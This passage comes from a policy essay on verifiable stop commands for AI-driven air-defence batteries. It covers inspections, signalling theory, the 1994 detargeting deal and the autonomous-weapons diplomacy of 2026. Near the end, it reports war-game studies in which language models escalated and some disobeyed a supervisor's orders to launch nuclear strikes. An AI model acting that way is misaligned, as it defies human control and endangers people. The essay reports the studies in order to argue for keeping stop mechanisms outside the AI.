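The Pentagon examined the idea soon afterwards. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), a study group considered destruct devices for the main types of American nuclear missile and for bombs. Its five options were "passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source". The government has released those names but not the committee's recommendation. The Navy had added coded locks to its missile submarines by 1996 or 1997, but Allen and Levin wrote in 2024 that no American missile could yet be recalled. The fear of sabotage is on record, but outsiders can't tell whether it was the deciding factor in 1992.

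The fear had some basis. *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* (Futter, 2016) reported that senior American officials were themselves considering cyberattacks on enemy missiles and command systems. They therefore had to assume that other governments were too.

Having no way to stop a missile is also dangerous. In 2022 an Indian missile veered off course and flew over Pakistan for several minutes before crashing near Mian Channu. According to Inkstick's *Can You Hack a Nuke*, Pakistan scrambled its jets because it did not know the missile had no nuclear warhead, and India said nothing. If India had destroyed the missile in those minutes and phoned to say so, Pakistan would have had much less to fear.

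The objection is weaker for the ministry's batteries than for nuclear missiles, because a crew can restart a battery but can't recover a missile that an enemy has destroyed in flight. A country's survival may also depend on its nuclear missiles reaching their targets. But restarting a battery afterwards would not help against an attacker who needs only a one-minute gap in the air defences.

### What inspectors learn besides the answer

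An inspector can learn something useful without stealing a code. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason rivals so rarely agree to limit their weapons. In their mathematical model, one state might secretly arm and the other wants to check. Inspections have to reveal enough to make cheating unprofitable, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

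Let t be the chance that inspectors would detect cheating. An agreement is possible only if some value of t satisfies both conditions:

t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max

t_min is the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating, and t_max is the highest chance that the inspected state can safely allow. If t_min is greater than t_max, no level of inspection can both deter cheating and be safe for the inspected state.

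The same reasoning applies to a stop command. Suppose the ministry promises a hostile neighbour that every battery near the border will have one, and in return the neighbour keeps its bombers 100 kilometres back.

1. The ministry could gain by secretly removing the stop command, since nobody could then use it against the batteries. Call this gain 3 points, and suppose that being caught would cost the ministry 10. Cheating stops paying when t × 10 is at least 3, so t_min is 30%.
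2. Because software is so quick to change, inspectors could reach 30% only with short-notice visits and thorough tests of batteries they chose themselves.
3. On those visits they would also see where the batteries hide, how the crews behave and how well the radio link works.
4. Suppose that with any t above 20%, the neighbour would learn enough to make a surprise attack worthwhile. Then t_max is 20%, and the agreement fails although both sides wanted it.

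The figures are invented, and the full model includes other factors, such as the chance that cheating succeeds before anyone notices. But the example shows why good intentions are not enough. According to Coe and Vaynman, if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

They expect the problem to be worst when the thing inspectors must check is small, quick to change and close to other secrets, as a stop command is. The ministry could raise t_max by keeping the stop command in a simple circuit separate from the radar and the AI, or by using cryptographic tools that prove a fact without revealing a design.

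Refusing inspection can raise suspicion even when a state has another reason to refuse, as Coe and Vaynman's case of Iraq shows. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a fear that the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. American suspicion did have some basis, because Iraq planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended. Similarly, a ministry that turns inspectors away from a battery might have a faulty stop command or might be protecting something else.

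Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed weaknesses in its forces. The most successful limits of the period covered large warships, which other countries could count through espionage. It is much harder to check a stop command from outside.

The three settings that Coe and Vaynman study (Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War) account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races, not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. Rivals have sometimes accepted inspections. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make them willing to take the risk.

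The theory is about rivals, but the ministry's audiences also include its own legislators and allies. Neither group plans to attack the batteries, so the main danger in telling them is that the information leaks or a spy obtains it.

### Whether the battery halts when it loses contact

The most important design choice for an outsider is what an air-defence battery does when it loses contact with its commanders. If it halts, it won't fire while out of their control, but an enemy could disable it by jamming the radio link. If it keeps operating, jamming helps the enemy less, but headquarters can't correct its mistakes.

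NTI's *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate* describes Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for launching a retaliatory nuclear strike even after American missiles had hit. The Soviet Union approved its development in 1974. An enemy would have gained little by cutting off the Soviet leaders, but the same feature would have made the system frightening in a false alarm.

The U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961) recommended the opposite approach for missiles still in their silos, a system that would keep each missile disabled until an enabling order arrived. One of the five options from 1992, "active enable", may have applied this idea to missiles in flight, so that a warhead would work only if it received a signal. "Active destruct" may have meant that the warhead would work unless a signal disabled it. The published summary does not define either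 term.

A rough calculation shows what the ministry has to weigh. Let a be the chance that a loss of contact is cover for an attack. Suppose that halting during an attack would do 50 times as much harm as carrying on when there is no attack, on average. Halting is then the better choice if:

(1 − a) × 1 > a × 50

This is true when a is below about 2%. In peacetime, faults or bad weather probably cause most lost links, so the battery should halt. In war, a could easily be 50%, and there are fewer airliners to hit, so the battery should carry on. But a also depends on what the enemy knows. Once the ministry announces that its batteries halt, jamming becomes a better way to begin an attack, and a rises.

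The ministry could therefore set the batteries to halt in peacetime and carry on in war, much as Frankel's destruct device would work until commanders switched it off. This arrangement is weakest in a crisis short of war, when the neighbour would most want the batteries to halt and the ministry would be most tempted to change the setting.

A second link to the battery would reduce the need to choose. In October 2010 a power failure cut 50 American nuclear missiles off from their crews for about 45 minutes, but an airborne command post could still have controlled them, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010). The ministry could add a buried cable or post an officer at each battery with a switch that needs no radio. It could also let a battery that has lost contact fire at incoming missiles but not at aircraft, which would protect airliners without leaving the base defenceless.

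### Secret keys instead of secret designs

Cryptographers normally assume that the enemy will eventually learn how a system works, so they design it to stay secure as long as the key is secret. A defense ministry can replace a stolen key in minutes, but might need years to replace a design. Allen and Levin apply this principle to nuclear missiles, arguing that an enemy who saw the digital design of an abort system still would not know which key to use.

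Keys can be protected from theft without making the stop command unreliable. Suppose each command site can send its part of the code 99% of the time, and a spy has a 10% chance of stealing the part held at any one site. Suppose failures and thefts at different sites are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that a genuine order can be sent | Chance that a spy gets enough to send one |
|---|---|---|
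| One site holds the whole code | 99% | 10% |
| Two sites, and both must take part | about 98% | 1% |
| Three sites, and any two must take part | about 99.97% | about 2.8% |

Frankel suggested the last arrangement for his destruct codes. It is better than a single site in both respects, but contacting two sites takes time, and a battery may have only ten seconds.

Even if the key is perfectly protected, an enemy can still use jamming or deception. For example, an enemy who makes a bomber look like an airliner can lead an honest officer to send a genuine stop order. Knowing how crews and software recognise an airliner helps that enemy most, and the ministry can't change those recognition methods every day as it could a key.

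Faulty equipment is another problem. Borja (2019) quotes a 2018 GAO finding that testers took control of new American weapon systems "using relatively simple tools and techniques". Allen and Levin also assume that nobody has tampered with the electronics. The principle is therefore a good reason to publish how a battery checks that an order is genuine, once independent experts have attacked the design and engineers have fixed the flaws they found. It does not justify publishing everything else.

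### Who could see what

Some disclosures are much riskier than others. This table starts with the safest.

| Disclosure | Public | Cleared legislators | Allies | Adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a stop mechanism exists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test totals | Overall totals | Totals for each condition | Totals for each condition | Overall totals |
| Response times | The limit, such as ten seconds | All measurements | All measurements | The limit, and what they can time at a demonstration |
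| Conditions of failure | No | Yes | Those that endanger their forces | No |
| The mechanism itself | General principles | Details, through technical staff | Details, if they operate the system | General principles |

An adversary can read anything the ministry tells the public. Admitting that a stop mechanism exists gives away little, because an enemy would probably assume it does. Overall test totals are also fairly safe to publish. They measure how often the stop command works when the owner uses it, which is of limited help to someone trying to trigger it from outside.

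Military officials may disagree about the totals. The US government has released only part of Strategic Command's instruction on testing nuclear weapons. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, the government keeps the performance figures secret and has also withheld some unclassified passages because a reader could combine them to work out secrets. A nuclear reliability figure is more sensitive than a stop command's, because an enemy could use it to estimate how many warheads to expect.

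The worry that an attacker could combine disclosed facts is reasonable. Suppose the ministry announces that the stop command worked in 282 of 300 trials. A few months later, a minister tells parliament that it worked in all 270 of the trials without jamming. Anyone can then subtract to find that the command worked in only 12 of the 30 trials with jamming. One office should therefore check each release against all the earlier ones, including releases to allies that might leak.

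The hardest disclosure decision concerns the conditions under which the stop command fails, because the people at risk need that information most. Allied pilots and legislators should know that the command failed in 60% of the trials with jamming. The neighbour also has a safety reason to want the figure, but could use it to plan an attack.

The ministry could still tell the neighbour what the batteries do when they lose contact in peacetime, while keeping the wartime rule secret. An enemy who jammed the batteries to exploit the peacetime rule would give some warning of an attack.

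## Whether a demonstration would build confidence between adversaries

The hostile neighbour's generals fear that a missile battery near the border will shoot down one of their aircraft by mistake, and that the fighting will spread before anyone can stop it. They also fear that the ministry is planning an attack and will use the batteries to protect its bombers as they return. A convincing demonstration of the stop command could reduce the fear of an accident, but it would do little to reduce the fear of an attack and might increase it.

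### How a stop command could calm a rival

Suppose a border incident has put two neighbouring countries' automated weapons on alert. One country thinks there is a 50% chance that the weapons will start firing at each other and nobody will be able to halt them. It expects to lose 100 aircraft if that happens while it waits, and 40 if it strikes first. On average, it would lose 50 aircraft by waiting, so striking first looks better. If it believed that officers could halt a clash, and put the chance of an uncontrolled one at 20%, it would expect to lose only 20 aircraft on average by waiting, and waiting would look better.

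A demonstration would build confidence only if both countries can halt their batteries. An officer who halts his while the neighbour's keep firing will lose them, and both sides know this. The two countries would therefore have to demonstrate their stop commands to each other.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in their 2021 CNAS paper, argue for confidence-building measures on the grounds that all countries share an interest in avoiding a war that nobody chose. They note that a soldier can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas an autonomous system follows its programming even when the rules no longer make sense. A stop command gives an officer a chance to apply the common sense that the system lacks.

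*AI and International Security*, a 2023 UN study by Puscas, describes how a technical weakness can become a crisis. An AI system malfunctions because it copes badly with unfamiliar conditions, another government misreads the result, and the two countries escalate. The study maps such risks to prepare for talks on confidence-building measures, but does not propose any particular measure.

CNAS proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the naval agreement of 1972. Its main attraction is that it would cover how weapons behave, which other countries can see even if they can't read the code. For example, states could adopt a "shoot-second" rule, under which their autonomous systems fire only after being fired at.

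The ministry could make a similar promise about stopping, for example that any battery that locks on to one of the neighbour's aircraft outside the ministry's airspace will drop the lock within ten seconds. Many military aircraft carry receivers that warn the pilot when a missile radar locks on, so the neighbour could time each case with its own equipment. The neighbour would not know whether an officer or the software had ended the lock, but it would see many more cases than in one day at a base.

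Rules of this kind have had mixed results. India and China agreed on several for their disputed border, and these did not prevent deadly clashes there in 2020. But both armies generally avoided using firearms, as the rules required, and CNAS thinks this probably reduced the number of deaths. A gunshot is hard to hide, which probably encouraged compliance. The United States and China signed agreements on avoiding air and naval incidents in 1998 and 2014, but the incidents continued.

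### Control without restraint

An aggressor also has reasons to want a stop command on its weapons. Its air-defence batteries must hold fire when its own bombers fly home, and its leaders will want to be able to end the war when it suits them. An aggressive ministry could therefore demonstrate the command as successfully as a peaceful one. A successful demonstration might also alarm the visitors, because a crew that handles twenty simulated raids without a mistake looks ready for war.

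A good demonstration can also make a later accident look deliberate. Suppose the neighbour thinks there is a 2% chance each year that a battery will shoot down one of its patrol aircraft by accident, and a 1% chance that the ministry will do it on purpose. If a battery shoots one down, the neighbour should think an accident is twice as likely as an attack.

After watching the stop command work, the neighbour's officers lower their estimate of the chance of an accidental shooting to 0.2% a year. Their estimate of the chance of any shooting falls from 3% a year to 1.2%. But if a shooting does happen, they would now see only a one in six chance that it was an accident. A government that would previously have asked for an explanation might now retaliate.

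The ministry can reduce this danger by being frank about the stop command's limits. If the visitors know that a battery can launch two missiles before it halts, and that the stop command sometimes fails under jamming, they will still see a shooting as a possible accident. The ministry also needs a way to explain itself quickly. CNAS recommends direct talks between armed forces, in which one side can privately ask what the other's autonomous vehicles are doing in a disputed area. Private talks put less pressure on officials to look tough, but the less two countries trust each other, the harder the talks are to arrange.

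Some governments may not want to reassure their rivals. The American strategist Herman Kahn compared nuclear threats to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can win, because the other driver then knows that he must swerve to avoid a crash. A weak state might likewise want its enemy to believe that its weapons will fire back automatically, whatever happens to its leaders. If it showed the enemy a stop command, the enemy might try to kill or frighten the officers who could use it.

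CNAS acknowledges that automatic retaliation can have a calming effect in nuclear strategy. A government that is sure its forces will strike back has less reason to launch them on an uncertain warning. But CNAS doubts that a state could convince anyone that its leaders had no way to stop such a system. Proving that no stop command exists is as hard as proving that a battery has no hidden switch.

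This argument is weaker for the ministry's batteries than for nuclear missiles. The batteries threaten only aircraft within range, and they can deter a raid by being good at shooting down bombers, even if the enemy believes someone can switch the batteries off.

Openness might also help the neighbour build better weapons. CNAS warns that if a state shares good methods of testing AI, its adversaries may field more reliable systems, which could be more dangerous in a war. The risk seems worth taking for stop commands, because the ministry's own pilots would be safer if the neighbour's batteries could also be halted.

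### When a signal is worth believing

The neighbour can learn something about the ministry's intentions from a demonstration only if an aggressive government would be less willing to give one. This is the idea behind a costly signal, an act that is credible because a state with other intentions would lose too much by doing it.

Suppose any government gains 3 points if its neighbour believes it is peaceful. A restrained government loses 1 point by making a certain disclosure, while an aggressive one loses 5. Disclosing would therefore leave the restrained government 2 points better off and the aggressive one 2 points worse off, so only the restrained government does it, and the neighbour can tell them apart.

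Now suppose the disclosure takes 1 point from each government. If the neighbour believed any government that disclosed, both would gain 2 points, so both would disclose. The neighbour can work this out, so it should not change its opinion of either. Each government might still disclose, because refusing could look suspicious.

In general, a signal separates the two only if:

cost to a restrained state < value of being believed < cost to an aggressive state

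Being believed could also be worth much more to a government planning a surprise attack than to a peaceful one, because the attacker would gain more from a relaxed neighbour. If it were worth 6 points to the aggressor, the aggressor would give the demonstration despite losing 5 points by doing so.

Governments vary, so a signal will rarely separate restrained ones from aggressive ones perfectly. Suppose 90% of restrained governments and 80% of aggressive ones would agree to demonstrate a stop command. If the neighbour initially puts the chance that the ministry is restrained at 50%, it should raise that to only about 53% when the ministry agrees. If 90% of restrained governments but only 20% of aggressive ones would agree to a different disclosure, the neighbour could raise its estimate to about 82%.

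CNAS discusses this problem in connection with marking weapons to show how autonomous they are, using paint, lights or radio signals. A fighter pilot can tip a wing to show another pilot the missiles underneath, and the other pilot believes the signal because the missiles are visible. But anyone can paint "human-controlled" on a drone, so a state would need strong reasons to mark its drones truthfully. A demonstration of a stop command is like the tipped wing because visitors see the battery stop, but it doesn't show them what the ministry plans to do with a battery it can control this well.

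### Disclosures that would cost an aggressor more

Some disclosures would make an attack harder to prepare or harder to excuse, so an aggressor should be more reluctant to make them.

| Disclosure | Cost to a restrained state | Cost to an aggressive state |
|---|---|---|
| One-day demonstration of the stop command | Some secrets about crews and timing | About the same |
| Promise to give notice before switching batteries to wartime settings | A little freedom in a crisis | Almost none, since it can break the promise when it attacks |
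| Sealed records that it must open after any shooting | Embarrassment about its mistakes | It loses an excuse for deliberate shootings |
| Foreign officers who live at the border bases | Privacy and some secrets | They might see it preparing an attack |
| Spare missiles stored several hours away from the launchers | A weaker defence against surprise | The neighbour might see the missiles moving forward |

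The sealed records have the closest connection to stop commands. An aggressive government might shoot down a patrol aircraft to test its neighbour's resolve, then blame the software. That excuse would be harder to use if the government had already handed over a hash of its logs and promised to open the relevant entries. The records would show whether an officer sent a stop order, and when. A restrained government would sometimes have to admit that its crew was slow, but it would usually prefer that to a war.

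An aggressor could still falsify the entries or refuse to open them as promised, but other governments would at least see the refusal and could draw their own conclusions.

Foreign officers living at the bases would also learn where the batteries are hidden, so even a restrained government might refuse to admit them. If both kinds of government refuse, the neighbour again learns nothing from the refusal.

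The last row has a precedent. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American strategic bombers off alert and ordered their nuclear weapons into storage. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps for Soviet bombers within days. Neither leader waited for a treaty. Reloading the bombers would have taken time, and the other country might have noticed, so the order was a stronger signal than a promise not to use them. The ministry could similarly store its spare missiles away from the batteries, but a battery that ran out of missiles during a raid would provide little defence.

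### The 1994 agreement to stop aiming missiles

On 14 January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced in Moscow that the United States and Russia would stop aiming their long-range nuclear missiles at each other by the end of May. Neither country could check the settings inside the other's weapons. Britain made a similar arrangement with Russia the same year, and Clinton and China's president, Jiang Zemin, made one in 1998.

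Some American missiles could sit in their silos without a target, but the older Minuteman III always needed one, so the Air Force aimed these missiles at the ocean. Russia said it had removed the targets from its missiles too. The old targets remained on file, and crews could restore them within minutes at most.

No inspector could confirm any of this. A missile looks the same whatever target its computer holds, and even a thorough inspection would have been out of date minutes later. Inspectors did have good ways to check some other facts about missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how they could tell the Soviet SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, from the permitted SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside, but their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons.

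Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent of the neutron test. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. Visitors can watch a launcher stop without understanding the neural network, but, as in 1994, the owner can change a setting as soon as they leave.

The 1994 agreement was almost worthless as a signal. An aggressive government could have signed it as easily as a peaceful one, because either could aim its missiles again before an attack. Clinton used the agreement politically, repeatedly telling American audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at their children, although he could not have known that this was true.

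The agreement did have some value as a safety measure. If an American missile had launched by accident with its peacetime settings, it would probably have come down in the ocean instead of on a Russian city, whether or not Russia believed the settings had been changed. Americans may have gained less from Russia's half of the agreement. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, warned that a Russian missile fired by accident would switch back to its wartime target.

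A false alarm showed how little the agreement had changed. On 25 January 1995, almost eight months after it took effect, Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising from Norway and thought it might be an American missile. When the alarm reached Yeltsin, his aides opened the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Specialists still disagree about how dangerous the alarm was. Even so, reliable communication with those crews would have been more useful that morning than the promise about targets.

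The ministry should therefore fit stop commands whether or not they reassure anyone. It could also reasonably publish its peacetime settings as a safety measure, provided it did not expect the neighbour to take them as proof of good intentions.

### What war games and surveys have measured

Nobody has yet had to calm a real crisis by demonstrating a stop command for military AI, so the best evidence about how leaders would react comes from games and surveys.

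*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game run by RAND, an American research organisation, about a crisis in East Asia in which the players had many autonomous weapons. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their weapons. This gives some support to the worry that governments will want rivals to fear an automatic response. But the exercise was small and exploratory, and other players might have behaved differently.

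Erik Lin-Greenberg used a more controlled design in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Different groups of national security professionals played the same crisis, but the enemy shot down a crewed aircraft in some versions and a drone in others. The groups that lost a drone responded less forcefully. If this holds outside the game, governments may have more time to sort out an accident when no one has died. But the drones had remote pilots, so the game did not test how players respond when a machine decides to fire.

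Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer studied a closer equivalent of a stop command in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), using a crisis game with 580 players. Some teams learned that they could hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and others that their own system was vulnerable. Teams that feared a hack did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. Confidence in being able to hack the enemy was more dangerous, because it encouraged teams to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Vulnerable teams tended to give local commanders or machines more authority to launch.

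Those results suggest two ways a demonstration could go wrong. If the visitors thought they could trigger the stop command themselves, they might become bolder. If the ministry suspected this, it might let its batteries keep operating without orders. The ministry should take both risks seriously but not assume they would occur, because the game concerned nuclear weapons, for which the stakes are far higher.

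*Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, reports a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans. Respondents' attitudes to autonomous weapons changed significantly with their beliefs about whether the weapons were more error-prone than ones operated by people. This gives some reason to think that good test results could reassure voters at home. It is weaker evidence about foreign generals, who have their own intelligence reports and whose job requires them to be suspicious.

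Other researchers have had language models play national leaders. In an experiment by Rivera and colleagues that Fujimoto and Benz summarise, five models chose actions such as trade talks, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, while another model worked out the consequences. All five showed some escalation. Peaceful actions were more common, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones, sometimes with little warning. Xu and colleagues later tested twelve newer models and found that some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

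That last result is another reason to keep the stop command outside the AI, but a language model's choices are weak evidence of how a general would react to a demonstration. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

None of these games or surveys tested whether proof that a stop command works changes what a rival does. An experiment to test this would be fairly simple to design. Every team would play a country whose patrol aircraft has just been shot down by a neighbour's automated battery. Half the teams would have watched that battery obey a stop order a month earlier, in a test whose conditions they chose. The researchers would then count how many teams in each half retaliated.

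The experiment would need to be large. If 50% of teams would retaliate without the demonstration and 30% would do so after it, the researchers would need about 93 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With five players per team, that is roughly 930 people, compared with 580 in the nuclear game. The researchers should also be prepared to find that the demonstration increases retaliation, because teams that had seen the stop command work might be more likely to think the shooting was deliberate.

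### The diplomatic record of 2026

Governments made several statements about human control of military AI in 2026, but none of the main ones requires a state to show a rival any evidence.

The February summit on military AI in Spain, known as REAIM, ended with a non-binding text of 20 principles. Thirty-five of the 85 countries attending signed it, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Of the two principles that concern evidence, one calls for robust testing and the other encourages states to share information on their national oversight arrangements "where consistent with national security". A government could satisfy the second by explaining which officials supervise its AI, without releasing any test results. It could also withhold that explanation on national security grounds.

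The United States and China did not sign, though the United States had been among about 60 countries that endorsed a more modest document at the earlier summits in The Hague and Seoul. According to Dawn, some delegates blamed tension between Washington and its European allies for the reluctance to sign. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. If she is right, even fewer countries would have signed a document that required them to demonstrate a stop command.

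The United States and China made more progress in talks with each other. Axios reported that after a summit in September, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

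An aggressor can easily make a spoken promise about human involvement, so it is a weak signal. The promise is also vague, because an officer who approves a whole day's operation in the morning is in a sense involved. The incident channel could be more valuable. If an American or Chinese weapon fired by mistake, officials could use the channel to say they had halted it, and might eventually agree on what records to send as proof.

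The longest negotiations took place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts had been working on elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's December draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), stated that countries should ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism such as self-destruction or self-deactivation. The "and/or" would let a state fit a timer without giving its officers a stop command. The draft also set no time limit for deactivation.

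Most of the checks in the draft were internal. The draft called for states to test the weapons in realistic simulations, train their operators, and have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that may have broken the laws of war. It encouraged countries to share how they conduct legal reviews, but only voluntarily and with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. It contained no provision for showing outsiders that a weapon could be deactivated.

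On 1 September, Human Rights Watch's statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged the experts to keep a paragraph on human control that included the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Austria welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also judged that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered it good enough to start negotiations.

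Some governments wanted to keep control of the evidence. According to a United Nations transcript from the last day, Turkey said nobody should read the report as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Demonstrations would still be possible, since they need not reveal any of these. Russia's position leaves less room for them. Its delegate called human control important but said each state should decide the forms and methods of that control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week. Visitors to a demonstration would then have no common standard for judging what they saw.

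When the Convention's members met in November to decide what to do next, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to begin negotiating binding rules. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the Convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

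On 21 November the conference settled for a compromise. Experts will draft an agreement in 2027 and 2028, and only then will governments decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", but Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

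The experts could use those two years to add a clause on evidence. It might call for each state that fields an autonomous weapon to demonstrate its stop command once a year, on a unit that visitors choose. Russia or the United States could block the clause, and a state that accepted it would still have proved only that it can stop its weapons. But two hostile neighbours could begin without waiting for everyone else to agree, using one battery each and a telephone line between the officers who hold the stop commands.
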